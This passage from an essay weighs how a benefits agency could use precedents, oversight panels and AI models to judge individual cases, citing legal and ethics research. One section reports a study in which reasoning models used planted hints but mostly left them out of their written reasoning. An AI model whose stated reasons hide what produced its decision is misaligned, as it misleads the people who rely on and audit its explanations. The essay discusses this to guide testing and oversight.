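The agency can't judge every possible combination of facts either. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. At ten hours of panel time each, judging them all would take 10,240 hours, or 23% of the reviewers' year. Twenty facts can combine in more than a million ways, which is more than the agency's annual renewals. Panels can skip most combinations, because many will never occur and many facts won't affect the answer, but they can't be sure which ones are safe to skip.

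### Mistakes and overruling

A wrong precedent can do more damage than a wrong decision, because later officials copy it. Suppose the agency has three precedents about similar situations, two that correctly support continuing payments and one that wrongly supports stopping them. A reviewer who selects all three and follows the majority will continue the payments.

Now suppose that two later claimants resemble only the wrong precedent, so they lose their payments, and the agency adds both decisions to its precedents. The next reviewer with a case like the first finds three precedents for stopping payments and two for continuing them. The wrong precedent outnumbers the two sound ones only because the agency counted copies of it. To prevent this, the agency should count only its panels' own decisions as precedents, not the decisions it derives from them.

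A system that reuses earlier judgments also needs a way to overrule them. Chen and Zhang's method treats past decisions as reliable, so it has no step for this. Courts overrule themselves, though sometimes only after decades. In 2022, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected a right to abortion. Sunstein had once given *Roe* as an example of a fixed point in American law.

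A new panel's disagreement shouldn't be enough to overrule a precedent, or claimants' results would depend on who was sitting that month. The case for overruling is stronger if the first panel lacked an important fact or the law has changed. The agency can also look for precedents that the software often retrieves but reviewers nearly always mark as not applying, since this may mean that staff are quietly avoiding a bad decision.

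If the agency records which precedents it used in each decision, it can find everyone affected by a precedent that turns out to be wrong. If overruling the precedent would help them, the agency should reopen their cases. If it would hurt them, the agency should apply the new view only to future cases, because people may have relied on the old one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to govern a very large system through a few careful judgments. It hears appeals against decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board received 558,235 cases in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases.

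Only 32 of these were standard decisions, which involve an in-depth review, and two more were urgent. The other 31, nearly half, were summary decisions, which the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes as cases where Meta reversed its decision after the Board had selected them. The Board chooses its cases, so that share doesn't show how often Meta is wrong, but it suggests that many other users would have benefited from a second look.

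These rulings bind Meta on whether particular posts stay up. To affect other users' posts, the Board recommends changes to Meta's rules, but Meta can decline them, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. In 2022, for example, the Board considered a post that showed the sexual assault of a woman in India. It recommended an exception for certain posts that raise awareness of such abuse. Over three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 pieces of content that met the new criteria. The case affected thousands of posts because Meta turned it into a rule, not because moderators compared each post with it.

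Meta has committed to implement, or to explore implementing, 80% of the 326 Board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Board applies a stricter test, which is whether published information shows that Meta carried out a recommendation. By August 2025, 60 of the Board's 317 recommendations had met that test fully and 47 partly, about a third in all.

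Choosing cases has been a problem here too. In 2026 the Board reviewed for the first time how Meta permanently disables accounts, in a case Meta had referred to it. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports that the account had 70,000 followers and had posted threats against a journalist. The Board upheld the ban. Most of the hundreds of public comments it received were instead about bans that came with no explanation and no chance to appeal. A ruling about an obvious offender is little help to people who don't know what they did wrong, although the Board used the case to criticize Meta's procedures and plans to take more like it.

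An appeals body can hear far more disputes if it doesn't try to set policy through each one. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes from users of online platforms in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible for review. When the centre could see the disputed post, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. These reviews help the people who complain, but a platform that corrects only its decisions on those posts will keep making the same mistakes.

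An article excerpted by The Living Library proposes that AI companies set up internal courts to interpret their models' rules. The rulings would build into "a kind of synthetic common law". A company could apply them to its models more directly than Meta can apply the Board's rulings to thousands of human moderators. But the company would also choose the judges and probably the cases, so outsiders would need to see both.

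### When precedents become a rulebook

A large stock of binding precedents can work like a general rule. If software retrieves the cases, a language model selects among them and the majority decides, the agency has settled the answer before the claimant applies. This may be a better rule than one about missed interviews, because it can take account of many more facts. It is also harder for a claimant to read, since she can look up a deadline but can't easily work out which 15 of several hundred cases the software will retrieve for her. The agency could help by publishing each precedent with the reason for it and telling her which ones it used.

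The deliberation that remains happens mainly in the second step, when somebody can say that a precedent doesn't apply to this person. If a reviewer needed one minute for each of 15 precedents per renewal, checking all the invented agency's renewals would take 250,000 hours, but its reviewers have 45,000. In that time they could check 180,000 renewals, three times as many as they can review properly at 45 minutes each. A language model would have to select the precedents for the rest.

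Those 15 minutes would also leave no time to phone anyone, so the comparison would depend on what was already in the file. If Omega Young's file had recorded only a missed interview and a lapsed deadline, the closest precedents would probably have been cases of people who had ignored the agency's letters. Even if a panel had already decided that hospital patients should keep their coverage, nothing in her file would have led the software to that case.

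## Letting an AI system deliberate on each case

Precedents let a limited amount of human thinking guide many cases. A language model might remove the limit, because it can read every claimant's whole file, compare her situation with the purpose of the rule, decide whether to depart from the rule, and write down why.

Suppose the invented agency pays $1 per renewal for an AI system to deliberate. A million renewals a year would then cost $1 million, compared with $30 million for a reviewer to spend 45 minutes on each. In the earlier comparison with a general rule, judging each case cost $55 more and prevented two wrong decisions in every hundred, so it paid off only if a wrong decision did more than $2,750 of harm. If a model prevented the same two mistakes for an extra $1 per case, the threshold would fall to $50. Wrongly stopping someone's benefit nearly always does more harm than that,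 so the agency could no longer say it had too many cases to consider each one.

A model might have an advantage even over a person with plenty of time. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, point out that people have limited attention and working memory, and that their intuitions about a long case change depending on which part they are thinking about. A suitably trained system could consider more of the relevant facts at once, though the three philosophers want it to inform ethics committees, not replace them.

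The $1 is well spent only if the model really does prevent those mistakes.

### Learning from people's judgments

Before today's language models, researchers tried to teach machines morality from people's opinions about particular cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose a program that predicts what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial:

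1. Researchers ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which shouldn't.
2. They tidy up the answers, add features that philosophers have proposed, and check the list with new participants.
3. They show people pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as one with longer to live and another with more children. Participants pick a patient or flip a coin.
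4. Machine learning builds a model of each participant's choices, including how the features interact.
5. Researchers correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. If people choose differently once they know more, for example, the program should predict the better-informed choice.

In early surveys, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, religion and wealth shouldn't count, but they disagreed about criminal records and dependants. The surgeon would still make the decision, but a different answer from the program would give him a reason to think again.

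Because the program uses features that people named, it can give reasons they recognize. But it can't take into account anything they left out. Even the named features are hard to weigh, because the importance of each depends on the rest of the case. Having five children might count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

Learning from people's verdicts also limits how good a system can get. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare such a system with software that finds lung cancer on scans. That software can beat radiologists because its developers know which patients turned out to have cancer, including some the radiologists missed. No later test reveals the right answer to a moral question, so a system that learns only from an ethics committee's verdicts can at best match the committee. The committee's settled verdicts also tend to be on easier cases,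 so they may be a poor guide to harder ones, such as whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

Surveying the public also requires value judgments. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that somebody has to decide whose opinions count and how to combine them. They imagine software that decides whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If censoring it scores three moral points and leaving it online scores four, somebody still has to decide whether censoring it is wrong or merely second best.

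In 2021, researchers led by Liwei Jiang at the University of Washington introduced Delphi, an AI system that learned from millions of Americans' moral judgments. A user could type any action and get a verdict. Human raters accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for the language model GPT-3, according to the Nautilus article *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* But some of its verdicts were strange. Becoming a robot was "bad", but becoming a cyborg was "acceptable". It was fine to tell a Christian that God doesn't exist, but wrong to tell a Muslim.

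Jiang's team said that nobody should use Delphi for moral advice. An agency would have had a further problem. Delphi judged short descriptions, so whoever wrote the description would have largely determined the judgment by choosing which facts to include. For example, "stopping payments to someone who missed her interview" and "stopping payments to a cancer patient who phoned from hospital" can describe the same decision.

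### Written principles that leave room for judgment

AI companies now also write long documents about how their models should behave and use them in training. One is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). An earlier version listed separate principles, but the company now tries to explain its reasons, hoping that its model, Claude, will handle situations that no rule covers. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* gives an example of a rule that could backfire. A model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics might become better at meeting formal requirements than at helping people.

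Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. All three concerns apply to benefits. Wrongly stopping someone's payments can be disastrous, nobody has shown that models judge such cases reliably, and some claimants will learn which stories persuade the model. An agency could share Anthropic's general preference for judgment and still forbid the model to stop payments to anyone in hospital.

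On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) explains that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. The model should work out what OpenAI, the developer and the user want, rather than obey literally, and use judgment where it can't be sure. When helping someone compare job offers, for example, it may assume that she still wants the predictable hours she mentioned earlier, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it.

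Having a model follow the intentions behind a rule resembles Aristotle's idea of equity, but it gives little guidance on cases the rule's author had no view on. If the agency's intentions are harsh, a faithful model will carry them out.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. So an agency can learn from these documents what a company is aiming for, but has to test the model to find out how it decides.

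### How models judge cases in experiments

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge considered a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent didn't. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, as it had been of law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

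It isn't obvious which of them did better. A war criminal's pleasant character is a poor reason to decide his appeal differently. But a claimant's illness is often relevant to the rule's purpose, and the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have ignored that too.

In another experiment, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and made some mistakes, while the AI models made none, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner still doubts that such strict rule-following makes a good judge, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

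The most relevant evidence for a benefits agency comes from *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Each experiment set a legal rule against the justice of the particular case. People balanced the two. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Prompting them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

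Neither response is case-by-case deliberation. A model that behaved this way at the invented agency might enforce a missed deadline against a hospital patient under one instruction, and might pay a man who seems deserving even though his income is over the limit under the other. The agency could look for wording that produces something in between, but Katz and Zamir's results suggest this would be difficult with those models.

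The models' decisions at least had much less random variation than people's. That consistency would have helped the asylum applicants in Miami, whose chances depended heavily on the judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored between 70 and 74 on the multiple-choice test, while the examining committee expected more than 90%. GPT-4.1 was over 97% accurate at extracting formal details such as dates and parties, but across the three models, legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate. The best-written rulings could still look professional to a non-expert.

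Based on these results, a model could find the facts in a file and an official could weigh them. If this cut a review from 45 minutes to 20, the hypothetical agency's reviewers could properly examine more than twice as many cases.

#### Wording, inaction and good impressions

Small changes of wording can also change a model's advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question.

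In a benefits office, such a model might answer "no" to both "Should we stop her payments?" and "Should we continue her payments?" A bias towards inaction is just as much of a problem, because the agency's procedures determine what counts as inaction. Inaction protects the claimant if benefits continue until someone ends them, but cuts her off if they lapse unless someone renews them. The agency could ask both questions about every file and send contradictory answers to a person, which would cost only about $1 more per case.

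Even legal professionals can reach different conclusions when the same evidence comes in a different order, according to the psychologist Wills. An agency can check a model for this order effect by shuffling the documents in a file and running the model again.

People's opinions of a model's advice can't replace such tests. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. This suggests that claimants might accept a model's explanations, but the Polish examiners' experience is a warning that a well-written ruling can be badly reasoned.

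Much stronger models have replaced the ones in these experiments. The newer models probably make fewer legal errors, but it is less clear that they balance rules and fairness better, because rigidity may come from how a company trains a model rather than from a lack of ability. Cheung and her co-authors traced the biases they found to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Such faults could disappear in one version and return in the next, so an agency should repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

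### Whether the written reasons explain the decision

A model can always give a reason for its decision, but Posner doubts that the reason it gives is what produced the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence for this doubt in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

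Afrouzi makes a more fundamental objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, it would do so from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. We expect a judge to decide for certain reasons, and a correct prediction doesn't meet that requirement.

People aren't fully transparent either. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues note that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they came from, and Posner himself thinks judges' published opinions often differ from how they really decided. With software, an agency can at least remove the stated reason from the file and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the invented agency does this with 1,000 closed files in which the model continued payments and cited a hospital letter as the decisive reason. If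 the model now stops payments in 950, the letter usually mattered. If it stops them in only 300, then in most files something else was enough to produce the decision.

Testing can't fully answer Afrouzi, because a model might pass every test and still rely on correlation. But to a claimant, it probably matters more that the right facts change the result than how the model works.

The agency can also protect claimants by making the stated reason binding. If a claimant disproved the reason in her letter, her payments would resume, and the agency couldn't defend the old decision with a new reason. She would benefit even if the stated reason had never influenced the model.

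### The same mistake in every case

Suppose 2,000 of the invented agency's claimants miss an interview because they are in hospital. If 500 reviewers handled all the renewals and a tenth of them wrongly rejected that excuse, about 200 people would lose their payments. If a single model handled all the renewals and made the same mistake, all 2,000 people would lose their payments.

But, as with a bad general rule, a repeated mistake is easier to find. An audit of 5,000 files chosen at random from the full million would include about ten of the model's 2,000 mistakes, but only about one of the reviewers' 200. Ten similar mistakes would probably lead the auditors to the fault, and the agency could then correct the instructions and rerun every affected file. Correcting the reviewers would mean finding the 50 who were at fault. Both audits and appeals have to be handled by people, or at least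 with a different system, because a model that reviews its own decision will often repeat its mistake.

Choosing a model therefore means choosing how everyone's case will be judged. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, makes this point about breach of contract, where lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise or lets each party pay compensation instead of performing. Models differ, so picking one is itself a legal judgment. At a benefits agency, the purchasing department might make that judgment without realizing it. Before buying, the agency should run several models on the same few hundred files and have officials discuss those where the models' decisions differ.

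#### Panels of AI agents

The agency might hope to catch mistakes by having several agents judge each case and vote. That works if their mistakes are independent. If each of three agents is wrong in 10% of cases, two or more will be wrong together in only 2.8%. But copies of the same model share many of their mistakes. If every copy gets the same 8% of cases wrong, and the rest of each copy's mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong together in about 8.1%.

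| Who decides | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10% |
| Majority of three, with independent mistakes | 2.8% |
| Majority of three, with mostly shared mistakes | 8.1% |

Another idea is to have the agents argue. One could make the claimant's case, another the agency's, and a third could decide. If they are copies of one model, though, all three may overlook the same fact.

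The agency could plant hospital letters in test files. It could then compare how many letters such a panel finds with how many a single agent finds when its only job is to look for reasons the rule might not suit the claimant.

### Facts that are not in the file

A model that reads only the file has the same problem as the statistical model in the section on triage. If 1,000 files each show a missed interview and a missed deadline, and 20 of those people were in hospital, deliberating for longer will not identify them.

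The agency could use a language model to phone or write to all 1,000 claimants on the same day, in their own languages, and to follow up on unclear answers, which it could not do with a statistical model. This may be a bigger advantage than the language model's ability to weigh reasons, since the agency's reviewers have time to call only a small share of claimants.

Some people won't answer, and those in hospital may be among the least likely to. Suppose the model reaches ten of the 20 patients, and 400 of the other 980 also fail to reply. That leaves 410 silent claimants, ten of whom still qualify. Michigan's MiDAS system could treat silence as evidence of fraud. The hypothetical agency could instead keep paying all 410 for another month while it checks hospital records. If the average claimant receives $5,000 a year, paying the 400 who no longer qualify would cost about $167,000, or $16,700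 for each patient protected. That may well be worth it for someone in the middle of cancer treatment, but the agency should make this value judgment openly before the model starts calling claimants.

When people can explain themselves to a model, some will give false excuses. The model could check some of these against other records, but the man who missed three interviews would give it the same unverifiable explanations he would give a person.

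### What computing power can't settle

More computing power doesn't remove every limit on moral reasoning. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, includes an analysis of how computational resources enable and constrain ethical decisions. The limits are easiest to see when the goal is to choose whatever has the best consequences. Suppose an agency could either help a claimant or do nothing in each week of a year, and the effect of each choice depended on all the others. There would be 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, possible plans for the year. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need 52 days for one claimant, even if it could predict the result of each plan perfectly.

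Any real decision-maker has to take shortcuts, such as following a rule, looking only a few weeks ahead or ignoring effects on other people. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that if a program considers only some people and only the short run, the choice of those people and that period is hard to justify. A cheaper or faster model can consider more possibilities, but someone still has to decide which ones it may leave out.

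This is less worrying for benefits than for something like national economic policy, because deciding to give a hospital patient another appointment doesn't require comparing quadrillions of plans. Stenseke thinks developers should build moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work. For the agency, that would mean watching how good caseworkers handle missed interviews before writing any instructions for a model.

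### Whether a person has to be the author

Some people would object even to a model that passed every test. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, argues that AI may help people discover possible answers to an ethical question, but that its output never justifies any of them. A model can produce text in the form of a good argument, but in Rivelli's view the text becomes a reason only when a person assesses it, adopts it and takes responsibility for it.

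He sets five conditions for legitimate use of AI in ethical deliberation:

1. Identifiable people supply the decisive values and the final justification.
2. AI only helps to generate and draft options.
3. Each proposal takes the form of a clear, step-by-step procedure that people can check.
4. People alone accept, amend or reject it, and they record their reasons and any dissent.
5. They monitor the results, and revise or withdraw the procedure if it doesn't work as expected.

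These conditions would rule out using a model to decide individual cases. The invented agency could still ask a model to draft several versions of its missed-interview rule, including a stricter one and a more generous one. A committee would choose one without the model's help, and ordinary software would apply the chosen version.

Rivelli gives three arguments for keeping people in charge of values. First, facts alone can't determine which moral framework a machine should adopt. Second, every learning system needs built-in assumptions, and in ethics these involve values. Third, applying an abstract principle to a concrete situation takes judgment that belongs to the people in that situation. The first two arguments seem largely right, but they only show that people must choose the values, which a minister could do once for a million cases. The third does apply to individual cases, but it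 also counts against Rivelli's own solution. A fixed procedure is less capable of judgment than a language model, and it can't respond to a nun playing the organ unless the committee thought of someone like her or set the software to send unusual cases to a person.

Posner's better argument is about accountability. If the model departs from the rule in 10,000 cases, each time for a different reason, no official has endorsed any of those reasons. An official could take responsibility for the system as a whole, but she couldn't honestly say she agreed with every decision. That matters most when the decision is close and harms someone. Posner accepts that some cases could go either way. For those, he told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A claimant can question an official about that choice, and voters can replace the minister who appointed the official.

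Rivelli knows that a committee might simply approve whatever the model produces, so he would have the model present competing options and make people write their own justification. An agency could do the same for individual cases. The model would set out the best arguments for continuing and for stopping the payments, with the pages of the file that support each, but would not recommend a decision. The reviewer would then decide and write the reasons herself. This should make it harder to agree without thinking, though a model could still influence her by arguing one side better than the other.

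The agency could also let the model continue payments on its own, but require a person to make every decision to stop them. If the model proposed stopping 80,000 claimants' payments a year, the 30 reviewers would have just under 34 minutes for each. The model would already have found the relevant pages and tried to reach the claimant, so reviewers could spend most of that time phoning people the model hadn't reached and weighing what they said.
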